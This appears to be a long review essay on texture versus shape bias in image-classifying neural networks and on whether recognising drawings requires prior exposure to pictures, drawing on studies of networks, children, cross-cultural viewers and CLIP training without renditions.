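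A network trained on stylised images reached a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% on photographs, while one trained on photographs reached only 16.4% on stylised images. BagNet-9, which uses only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, scored 70.0% when trained and tested on photographs and 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised images. Tiny patches of a photograph therefore contain enough information for a network to classify it fairly well without learning larger shapes.

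Training ResNet-50 on both photographs and stylised images, and then on photographs alone, raised its top-1 accuracy on photographs from 76.1% to 76.7%. The network trained only on stylised images also did better on almost every degradation Geirhos and colleagues tried. The exception was blur, possibly because paintings contain a lot of fine detail.

Hermann and colleagues found that much milder changes in training also reduce texture bias. Standard training uses a random crop of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. A small crop may show an animal's fur but not its outline, which makes texture the more dependable cue. When they cropped every photograph at the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

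They also distorted colours and added blur and noise to half of the training images. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, in per cent, as they added the changes one by one.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
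| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + changes to 75% of images | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + longer training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Shape answers more than tripled, so the higher shape bias doesn't come only from ignoring texture. But shape bias is a poor guide to how well a network recognises drawings. Colour distortion alone produced most of the improvement on sketches, and the last two steps raised shape bias by 13.5 points without improving sketch recognition.

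Convolutional networks can also learn to classify images by shape. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The researchers concluded that texture bias comes mainly from the training data.

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues instead that the bias towards texture is built into convolutional networks, and that more data won't remove it. Kayyam trained small networks on pictures of striped squares and dotted circles, so that either shape or texture was enough to tell them apart. When Kayyam swapped the textures in the test pictures, the networks classified the pictures by texture.

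A vision transformer and a simple network without convolutions also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution can't be the only cause. The pictures were only 28 pixels wide, so a small square and a small circle had similar outlines. The experiment shows that networks may rely on texture when both cues work equally well in training, but it doesn't show that they can't learn shape.

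### Local contours without global shape

The word "shape" covers both the contours of an object's parts and the arrangement of the whole. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested the two separately. They began with 40 silhouettes on plain backgrounds, each filled with the texture of another object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19's top answer matched the shape in five images and the texture in four.

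VGG-19 gave the shape label a higher probability than the texture label for 14 of the 20 man-made objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that a short piece of contour is often enough to identify a man-made object. The claw of a hammer, for example, is distinctive, whereas many animals have similar local contours and differ mainly in their proportions.

They then chose six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised and made two altered versions of each. In one, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local contours. VGG-19 still had the correct label among its top five answers for five of the six, while people who saw each picture for one second got only 28% right. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave the outline a saw-toothed edge. People got 92% right, but the correct label was never among VGG-19's top five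 answers.

VGG-19 often labelled the jagged silhouettes as poodles or terriers, apparently because the edges looked like curly fur. Changing only the fine detail of a contour can therefore make a network misclassify an outline that people recognise easily. However, the test used only six pictures, and the scoring favoured the network by allowing it five answers and people only one. Jagged silhouettes are also unlike anything in ImageNet, so domain shift may account for some of the failures.

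Surface colour also affected VGG-19. When it was shown plain silhouettes of 40 objects, its top five labels included the correct one for 20 objects in black on white, but for only 7 in white on black and 9 in red on white. The choice of colours in a two-colour picture could therefore make a large difference to recognition, even when the contours stay the same.

### Objections to the cue-conflict experiment

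Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the texture view. They point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture. An aeroplane with the texture of clocks also has clocks all around it, so a network that adds up evidence from every position gets more evidence for "clock" than for "aeroplane". The texture also includes colour and local shape. For example, a texture made of many chairs contains their contours.

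The human results may be biased in the opposite direction. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which could have encouraged them to match shapes. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own experiment but did not repeat the cue-conflict test with them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence that the background matters. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, they tested 86 networks on cue-conflict images with the texture removed from the background. Shape bias rose substantially, about as much as after training on stylised images. Part of the measured texture bias therefore comes from texture outside the object.

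Burgert and colleagues also object to what the experiment measures. It shows which of two conflicting cues determines a network's classification, but the network may depend heavily on the other cue in ordinary photographs. To measure dependence, they removed one kind of information at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained.

### Removing one feature at a time

They used 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 everyday categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the nine squares, which leaves fairly long contours intact inside each square. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose squares are only about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, and removed colour by converting to greyscale.

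Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The table gives relative accuracy in per cent. The first ResNet-50 had basic training, and the second had a modern training procedure with stronger augmentation and a longer schedule.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
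| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (vision-language) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

With basic training, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when smoothing reduced texture and 83% when shuffling broke up global shape, but only 28% when shuffling broke up local shape. People also lost the most accuracy in the local-shape condition, but they kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape.

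Training made a large difference. When local shape was disrupted, the modern training procedure raised ResNet-50's score from 28% to 62%, nearly as high as the vision transformer's. EfficientNet stayed at 24%, so a newer training procedure doesn't always help. CLIP matched people almost exactly.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also finds that adding language to training makes image networks rely more on shape, though it measures this with cue-conflict images.

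The features a network depends on also vary with the kind of image it is trained on. ResNet-50 depended more on colour when Burgert and colleagues trained it on medical images, and more on texture when they trained it on satellite and aerial images.

Several features of the experiment probably make the networks look less dependent on texture than they are. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence. They are therefore likely to show the object clearly and with several cues, so a network can lose one cue and still answer correctly. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, relative accuracy averaged 62% after smoothing and 24% after shuffling 36 squares. Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the categories, but the loss from smoothing was nearly twice as large as in the 16-category test.

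The human results are also limited because each person saw only one version of each photograph, so only about four people saw any particular version. The scoring was stricter for networks, which had to give the right category more than half of their total probability. When the highest-ranked category counted as the answer instead, the basic ResNet-50's score for local shape rose from 28% to 36%, still far below people's.

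The alterations also differ in strength, which is a harder problem. Smoothing left about 52% of the texture by two measures of fine detail, while shuffling 36 squares left 18% of the shape by a comparable measure. Shuffling also creates false edges where unrelated squares meet. The larger loss could therefore come from the stronger alteration or the new edges, rather than from a greater dependence on shape.

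### Comparing alterations of equal strength

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They describe each image by its variation in brightness and colour at several scales and positions, without using a trained network. They then measure how well these descriptions separate the 16 categories:

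J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0 if an alteration leaves the categories as separate as before. If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, SDI is 0.25. Two alterations with the same SDI reduce the separation between categories by about the same amount.

Jiang and colleagues used ordinary Gaussian blur to reduce texture and warped the image like a rubber sheet to disrupt shape. At equal SDI, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy to blur than to warping. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, whereas Burgert and colleagues concluded the opposite.

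The two results may be compatible because the alterations were different. Gaussian blur weakens contours along with texture, while warping bends contours but mostly keeps them sharp and connected. A network that depends on local contours should be impaired more by blur than by warping, as these networks were. Repeating the comparison with edge-preserving smoothing and shuffled squares at equal SDI would show whether the matching or the new alterations changed the result.

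Jiang and colleagues used the same 800 original images both to find the directions that best separate the categories and to serve as the reference for SDI. With up to 512 measurements per image, this probably makes the originals look more separable than new photographs would. SDI may therefore partly measure how far an alteration moves the images from the pattern fitted to the originals, as well as how much useful information it removes.

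### Measuring shape and texture separately

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often can't make out the texture in cue-conflict images. They asked 88 people to identify the shape in some pictures and the texture in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's answers for cue-conflict images scored 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People may have chosen the shape so often in the original experiment partly because the texture was hard to recognise.

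Kim and colleagues also criticise shape bias as a score. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%, although the second uses both cues far better. They therefore made separate shape pictures and texture pictures, and scored each kind by the rank of the correct label among all 1,000 ImageNet categories:

sensitivity = the average of 1 / rank over all pictures

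If the correct label ranks first, second and hundredth for three pictures, sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.50. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities. It was 0.49 for a standard ResNet-50, which is almost balanced, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images.

This balance depends on the choice of categories. Kim and colleagues chose 20 whose cues both people and networks could recognise. Half, such as clocks and hourglasses, have a distinctive shape, and half, such as strawberries and brain coral, a distinctive texture. The result shows that ResNet-50 can use a clear shape when shape is the only cue, but not whether it uses shape or texture to recognise a cat, which has both.

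### Recognising the whole arrangement

Doshi and colleagues tested whether networks can recognise objects by global shape alone. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because both pictures use the same pieces, a network can't tell the two animals apart by texture. A pair counts as correct only if the network names both animals, and guessing among the nine categories would get about 1% of pairs right.

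ResNet-50 got 17% of the 72 pairs right, and BagNets got at most 6%. A vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs got 24%. SigLIP, a vision-language model with a transformer of the same size and similar accuracy on ImageNet, got 78%, and the best networks did almost as well as people. How a network learns therefore matters much more on this task than whether it is a transformer.

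Training on stylised images raised shape bias but hardly changed this score. It probably teaches a network to ignore texture without teaching it to combine the parts of an object. If ImageNet networks did badly because the pictures look like paintings, a network trained on stylised images should do much better, since its training images include painted surfaces. Stylised training may still help with line drawings, as it did in the study by Singer and colleagues, because a careful drawing preserves local contours.

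Doshi and colleagues also investigated how DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, got 61% of the pairs right. Its score fell sharply when they let each patch in the middle layers exchange information only with its close neighbours, but barely changed when they blocked the close neighbours and left the distant patches. The network evidently recognises the animals by relating parts that are far apart.

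Much of the remaining dispute is about whether to call small-scale structure texture or shape. A tuft of fur is texture and the claw of a hammer is local shape, but both consist of short edges close together, and no alteration removes one without affecting the other. There is stronger evidence that standard networks trained on photographs depend heavily on such structure and make little use of the overall arrangement of parts.

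### Why smoothing and quantisation differ

Edge-preserving smoothing and quantisation to two colours both make a photograph look simpler, but quantisation lowered accuracy much more. The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing in the 16-category test, while Hou's ResNet-18 kept only 13% of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 with two colours. Part of this gap comes from CIFAR-100's larger number of categories and much smaller images. Smoothing also removed more than a third of the accuracy in a test on all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

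A likely explanation for the rest is that smoothing preserves local contours, while quantisation to two colours destroys some and adds false ones. As described earlier, thresholding can do both to a face lit from one side. Smoothing would keep the face's outline and gradual shading.

This is an inference, because none of these studies measured the effect of lost and false contours in quantised photographs. The jagged silhouettes are the closest evidence, since they show that false local contours can make a network misclassify an object even when its outline is otherwise intact. The results with shuffled squares are also consistent with it, because shuffling breaks real contours and creates false ones. But two-colour images also lose most of their hues, which alone halved accuracy on CIFAR-100 in Singh's test, and their large flat areas of a single colour may be unlike the images a network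 was trained on, whatever their contours look like.

An experiment could separate these causes by starting with greyscale photographs of normal size, so that hue plays no part. Researchers would reduce each photograph to black and white and mark which real contours had disappeared and which false ones had appeared. They would then make three more versions of the original greyscale photograph:

- one with the false contours added and everything else left as it was
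- one with the lost contours smoothed away and no false ones added
- a control with brightness changes of the same average size, but gradual enough to create no new edges

People would then classify all the versions, as would networks trained on ordinary photographs. If contours are the main cause, the first two versions should each account for much of the loss, and the control should do little harm. If the control did as much harm as the added contours, the unfamiliar pattern of light and dark would be a better explanation. The result for the jagged silhouettes suggests that false contours would harm networks more than people.

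## Must a viewer have seen drawings in order to understand them?

Networks fail on many drawings partly because they learned from photographs. People's skill with drawings might also come from the pictures they have seen, since nearly everyone in an industrial society grows up among posters, cartoons and road signs. In *Sensory Optimization*, Evans (2019) describes two opposing views on the origin of this skill.

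According to the art-specific position, understanding a stylised picture requires abilities specific to art. These may come from an evolved "art instinct" or from learning a visual language in which marks stand for things by convention. Ordinary vision is enough according to the generalist position, since someone who has learned to recognise horses by looking at real ones will also recognise a drawn horse, because the lines trigger the same recognition.

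A person raised without pictures could show whether the skill has to be learned from art. But if that person understood drawings, the reason could be either an instinct for art or ordinary vision. Networks have no evolved instinct for art, so if one learned only from real scenes and still understood drawings, that would favour the generalist position.

### A child kept from pictures

Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, studied a boy whose parents taught him words using only toys and other solid objects. They kept most pictures away from him and never named one in front of him. At 19 months he began to look for pictures himself. He glimpsed a horse on a television in the next room and cried "dog", and he pointed to a decal of babies on his high chair and said "baby". His parents could not ignore such remarks for much longer, so Hochberg and Brooks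 began testing him.

The boy saw 21 pictures of familiar things, such as a car, a shoe and a key. With one exception, he saw the line drawings of an object before any photograph of it, so he could not carry over an answer from the photograph. Two judges who had not been present listened to recordings of his answers and tried to identify the object he was naming. They knew there were eight possible names. Hochberg and Brooks counted only the drawings that both judges identified correctly, and calculated that the probability of getting so many by chance was well under 1%.

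The study tested only one boy, and he had seen some pictures before. He often passed a Japanese print at home and billboards on the road. Six times he also came across a picture book, which his parents took away, or glimpsed the label on a jar of baby food. The recordings were also hard to follow, so the judges may sometimes have heard "shoe" when he was saying "thank you" for a card.

Hochberg and Brooks argue that nobody had ever told the child they studied what a picture showed, so he could not have learned to link pictures with objects the way he learned words. This is good evidence against the idea that outline drawings are an arbitrary code that has to be taught. But he may still have learned something about pictures just by looking at billboards.

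### Infants, older children and monkeys

Studies of infants also suggest that some recognition comes early. *Picture recognition in animals and humans* (Bovet and Vauclair, 2000) describes an experiment with five-month-olds who had no experience of photographs. After getting used to a live face, the infants showed no new interest in a photograph of the same person, but looked longer at a photograph of someone of a different sex with different hair. They did not react to a new person of the same sex with similar hair, so they seem to have matched only rough features. In another study, twelve-month-olds could match a real object to an outline drawing after looking at the object for 30 seconds, but not after 15.

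Older children still find line drawings harder than photographs. *Cross-Contextual Variability in Children's Early Understanding of Visual Media* (Zhu, Kilonzo and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which children aged 3 could match a black-and-white line drawing to the real object, but children aged 2 and 2.5 could not. Yet in another study it cites, experimenters taught children aged 18 and 24 months the word "whisk" from a line drawing, and nearly all of them then applied it to a real whisk. The younger children in the matching experiments may therefore have had trouble with the task as well as the drawing.

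Zhu and colleagues also separate recognising what a picture shows from understanding that it refers to something else. Nine-month-olds try to pick up the toys in colour photographs, which suggests that they recognise the toys but not that they understand what a picture is. They do this less with cartoons and least with line drawings. Most arguments about networks concern only recognition.

Some monkeys also recognise photographs, though they have no art, so an art instinct can't be necessary for every kind of picture recognition. Bovet and Vauclair report that rhesus monkeys with no experience of pictures retreated from slides of other monkeys' faces, threatened them and called out. But two chimpanzees new to photographs did no better than chance during their first four days of matching objects to photographs. These results provide little evidence about drawings.

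### Adults who grew up with few pictures

If ordinary vision is enough, adults who have seldom seen a picture should understand one with little or no help. The evidence is mixed, and much of it is old anecdotes. In *Pictorial Perception and Culture*, Deregowski (1972) quotes a missionary in what is now Malawi who said that people could not see the ox and the dog in a black-and-white picture until someone pointed out a horn, a tail and a nose. Another report describes an audience that fled when a picture of an elephant appeared on a screen. Zhu and colleagues mention a Maasai man from rural Tanzania who remembered seeing only scratches on the page when he first came across line drawings at school.

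Even the reports of failure give limited support to the idea that drawings are a code viewers must learn. In several of them, people saw the object soon after someone pointed out its parts. If drawings were arbitrary symbols, learning them would take longer, and a hint about one picture would not reveal a whole animal. Still, Bovet and Vauclair describe a study in which people in a remote part of Ethiopia recognised drawings only gradually and seemed to find the task stressful.

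Familiarity with the object matters too. According to Deregowski, an adult from a remote African village would rarely choose the wrong toy animal to match a picture of a lion, but would probably choose at random for a photograph of a kangaroo. This follows from the generalist position, because a picture cannot trigger ordinary recognition of a kangaroo in someone who has never seen one.

Seeing depth in pictures seems to depend more on experience than recognising objects does. The psychologist William Hudson tested this with a picture of a hunter aiming a spear at an antelope, with an elephant drawn small to show that it is far away. Many African children and adults named all three correctly but thought the elephant was close to the hunter. *Understanding Pictures*, a study of literate and non-literate people in Nepal, similarly found that all the groups understood cartoons as easily as photographs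 but had difficulty with perspective and proportion.

Some art also uses conventions that an outsider has to learn. Deregowski gives the example of animals drawn by peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast of North America, who spread the body flat as if it had been split open and added symbols for particular features. He argues that such highly stylised art is unlikely to make much sense outside its own culture. The two positions may therefore apply to different kinds of picture, with the generalist position strongest for a plain outline of a dog.

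### Two-tone pictures and the Pirahã

*Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults* (Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues, 2014) is the most relevant cross-cultural study for colour quantisation. The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers in the Amazon who have little contact with pictures. Yoon and colleagues blurred ten photographs of local animals and people and reduced them to black and white. Nine Pirahã adults and eight people at Stanford University had to point to an eye or a person in each two-tone image. If they failed, they saw the photograph alone, then side by side with the two-tone image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

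| Picture | Pirahã | US participants |
|---|---|---|
| Two-tone image alone | 22.5 | 72.5 |
| Photograph alone | 90.3 | 100 |
| Two-tone image beside its photograph, if missed before | 31.6 | 100 |

The Pirahã recognised most of the photographs, so they understood the task and knew the animals. But the photographs helped them much less with the two-tone images. Young American children had similar difficulty in earlier studies. Yoon and colleagues suggest that people in societies full of pictures, maps and writing acquire a "perceptual literacy", which helps them use one picture to interpret another.

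US participants could have scored well by pointing to the same spot on both cards. To check this, Yoon and colleagues cropped the two pictures differently so that the eye was no longer in the same place, and ten other students still got 94.2% right.

However, the choice of images favoured the US participants. The experimenters adjusted the blur and threshold until they found each image hard to recognise without the original photograph and easy with it. Images chosen by Pirahã viewers might have given a smaller difference. The exact numbers are also uncertain because there were only nine Pirahã participants. Still, the study suggests that recognising what a hard two-tone photograph shows takes more than a mature visual system and familiarity with the animal. It doesn't show the same for line drawings, where an artist has already chosen the useful contours.

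### How a photograph-trained network can make pictures

Evans proposes using networks to run a deprivation experiment that would be unethical and impractical to run on people. A network trained on ImageNet has seen very little art, and its training never requires it to recognise what a painting or drawing shows. If it can still recognise what stylised pictures show, its ability to recognise ordinary objects must extend to art. The same might then be true of people.

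Evans knew of little research that simply showed paintings to such networks. In one study, a network that locates objects did fairly well on European paintings, though much worse than people. He therefore bases his argument mainly on two techniques that use a trained network to make pictures.

Feature visualisation searches for a picture that produces the strongest possible response in some part of the network. For a category such as "fox", the goal is

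x* = the image x for which f(x) is largest

where f(x) is the probability that the network gives to "fox". The program starts with random noise or a photograph and keeps the network's weights fixed. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the probability, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats the process many times.

The resulting pictures can look like animals, even though the network learned only to tell animals apart. When the program maximises the response of individual features instead, the middle layers produce dogs' snouts and the tops of screws, and earlier layers produce grids, spots and zigzags. Evans compares these pictures to superstimuli, which are exaggerated versions of natural stimuli that provoke a stronger response than the originals. Abstract patterns and caricatures might affect people in a similar way.

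Style transfer, the method behind the cue-conflict images, combines the content of one picture with the style of another:

x* = the image x for which α × L_c(x, photograph) + β × L_s(x, painting) is smallest

L_c measures the mismatch with the photograph in a late layer, L_s measures the mismatch with the painting's colours and textures, and the weights α and β set the balance between them. Evans used this method to turn a photograph of a dog into pictures that look like crayon drawings or abstract paintings. He argues that the network must still detect the dog in these pictures, although its training images included no dogs with such textures.

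### Working within the limits of a woodcut

A painting style is a flexible goal for the program, but a physical medium sets strict limits. A simple woodcut has one colour of ink, and the artist can only cut wood away, so each point prints either black or white. Very fine detail is impossible. Evans suggests replacing the style term with these limits. In symbols, the task becomes

x* = the print x in W for which L_c(x, photograph) is smallest

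where W is the set of all prints that the artist could make by cutting the block. The best print might differ from the photograph at almost every pixel and still produce a similar response in the network's late layers. Parallel cuts could represent a grey shadow, for instance, and a cut that separates a dark dog from a dark background might be worth more than an accurate shade. Evans calls this "Medium Transfer".

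The two-colour quantisers trained for networks work under a similar limit, although they are usually trained to produce images that a network will label correctly. CLIPasso, which draws with a fixed number of pen strokes, is even closer to Evans's idea. But CLIP, the network that guides it, was trained on a web collection that probably included many drawings, so CLIPasso's success is not evidence about a network trained without art.

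Evans thinks human artists search in a similar way. They can't calculate how each mark will affect the brain, but they can make a mark, look at the result and change it. They can also judge whether a drawn ear looks typical of a dog, or whether stripes are enough to suggest a tiger. Planning, experience and advice make the search much faster than blind trial and error. The search can also continue over generations, as when medieval painters made small changes to earlier Madonnas.

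If this is right, people could have invented drawing as soon as they were intelligent enough to search in this way, without a special instinct or an agreed code. Evans limits the claim to basic visual art. He finds it hard to see how the same process could explain a painting that conveys an intellectual idea or the experience of a particular war.

### Are generated pictures evidence of understanding?

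A network's strong response to a picture made by feature visualisation is weak evidence that the network understands pictures, because the program changed the pixels to produce that response. Adversarial images also get strong responses, and people see nothing of the intended object in them. Evans replies that people do recognise the dog in his style-transfer pictures. But he started those pictures from the photograph of the dog, so much of its outline could have survived regardless of what the network understood.

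Researchers also influence the results of feature visualisation. They often add constraints that suppress fine noise, and Evans's examples of whole animals came from a network trained to resist adversarial changes. Some of the resemblance to art may come from these choices.

Drawings by people are a better test because nobody adjusted them to suit the network. Singer and colleagues' results for the middle layers of VGG-16 support Evans's claim that features learned from photographs extend to drawings. But the network failed to name most of the drawings, so useful features were not enough for recognition, at least in this old convolutional network.

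### Abstract prints that people and networks recognise

The artist and researcher Tom White tested generated pictures on networks that had not been used to make them, and on people. His paper *Shared Visual Abstractions* (2019) describes a program that designs simple ink prints. The program randomly varies the position and thickness of the strokes and the colour of the ink, and keeps changes that raise the score for a chosen category in a group of ImageNet networks. White printed the designs on paper and photographed the prints.

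A print made for the category "tick" scored very highly as a tick in all 13 networks White tested. White had not used seven of them to make the print, and one of those seven gave it a higher tick score than any of the 50 photographs of ticks in ImageNet's validation set. White also trained networks on photographs of human eyes and faces and used those networks to design a print. Google's commercial image-recognition service labelled it "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash". White did not know what images that service had been trained on.

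For the human test, White showed 12 students four pairs of prints. Both prints in a pair represented the same object, and the students chose its name from "chicken", "tripod", "cabbage" and "starfish". All 12 named every pair correctly. A student guessing at random would get all four right once in 256 attempts, or once in 24 if they used each name once, so luck can't explain why all 12 did.

The survey was easy in other ways, though. The four objects have very different shapes, and seeing two prints of each helped. A student who recognised the starfish and the tripod had only two names left for the other pairs. White gave every student a list of names, and Reining and Wallis found that such a list makes a large difference with two-tone images. The students had also grown up with drawings. The survey therefore shows that people who are used to drawings can match the prints to objects, but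 not that a person new to pictures could.

White connects the prints with the cartoonist Scott McCloud's 1993 description of cartooning as "amplification through simplification". A cartoonist removes the details specific to one face, for example, so that the drawing can stand for many people and its meaning becomes stronger. According to White, too much detail ties a picture to one example of a category, while too little makes it also fit other categories.

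The tick print fits this idea because it produced a stronger response than detailed photographs did. But the program searched for a high score, and feature visualisation can also produce strong responses with far more detailed pictures. Simplification alone usually weakens a network's response, as networks' lower accuracy on two-colour photographs shows. McCloud's claim holds only if the artist keeps the details that distinguish the object and removes the rest.

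### Removing drawings from the training data

ImageNet contains some art, for example on book covers and jigsaw puzzles, so networks trained on it are not fully deprived of art. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 0.4% to 1.2% of its training images, or roughly 5,000 to 15,000 pictures, are renditions. To see whether these matter, the researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on about a million ImageNet images that a filter had classed as photographs. These networks did about as well on renditions as networks trained on equally large samples of the original ImageNet. The small amount of art in ImageNet therefore probably doesn't undermine Evans's argument.

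Their main experiment concerned CLIP, which does much better on renditions than most networks trained on ImageNet. They began with LAION-200M, a collection of about 200 million captioned web images with near-duplicates removed. At least 7.9% of these are renditions, and the true share may be nearer 14%.

To find the renditions, an annotator sorted 19,000 of the images into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases. The annotator judged mainly by texture, counting pictures with fine, natural texture as photographs and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Photographs that had lost much of their texture through editing also counted as renditions, so the definition should include many heavily posterised photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained two classifiers on these labels and set the confidence thresholds high enough that 98% of the accepted images in a validation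 set were correctly classified. This produced sets of 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions, and left out most of the collection as uncertain.

They then trained new CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives the models' average accuracy in per cent on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions. The same classifiers had first removed images of the wrong kind from each test set.

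| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on photographs. The model trained on a random sample had also seen many ambiguous images, which might have helped it. But replacing some of the photographs with clear renditions restored the lost accuracy, so renditions alone can account for the difference. The loss was also similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so collecting more photographs seems unlikely to make up for the missing renditions.

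This is the closest anyone has come to Evans's deprivation experiment, and it gives his argument only partial support. The model trained on photographs got 17.8% of renditions right, far more than it would have by guessing among hundreds of categories. Some of what it learned from real objects therefore carried over to art, though a few renditions probably slipped through the filter and may have raised the score. Most of CLIP's usual skill with drawings comes from having seen such pictures.

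### What the experiment leaves open about people

CLIP's loss of accuracy doesn't show that people need the same experience. The model learned from separate still images with captions, whereas a child sees objects move, walks around them and picks them up. This could make outlines more important to the child, because a moving object's outline separates it from the background even though its texture may look much like its surroundings. People also use overall shape more than most networks do, and a line drawing keeps that shape. A visual system that depends on shape should need less practice with drawings than one that depends on texture.

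Evans acknowledges part of this problem. Photographs are already flat, still and framed, and people usually compose them to be easy to understand, which makes them "one step on the road towards art". He suggests training a network on video from two shaky, moving cameras, to imitate what a person's eyes receive. If such a network could name the objects in line drawings, ordinary visual experience would in principle be enough to understand them. If it failed, people might still understand drawings without having seen any before, through evolved features of human vision that the network lacks, and those features need not have evolved for art.

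Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. Experience of ordinary objects can therefore make drawings easier to learn, even when it isn't enough by itself. It may also have helped the adults who saw the ox and the dog only after someone pointed out the horn and the tail, although they needed a few hints rather than the millions of pictures CLIP needed.
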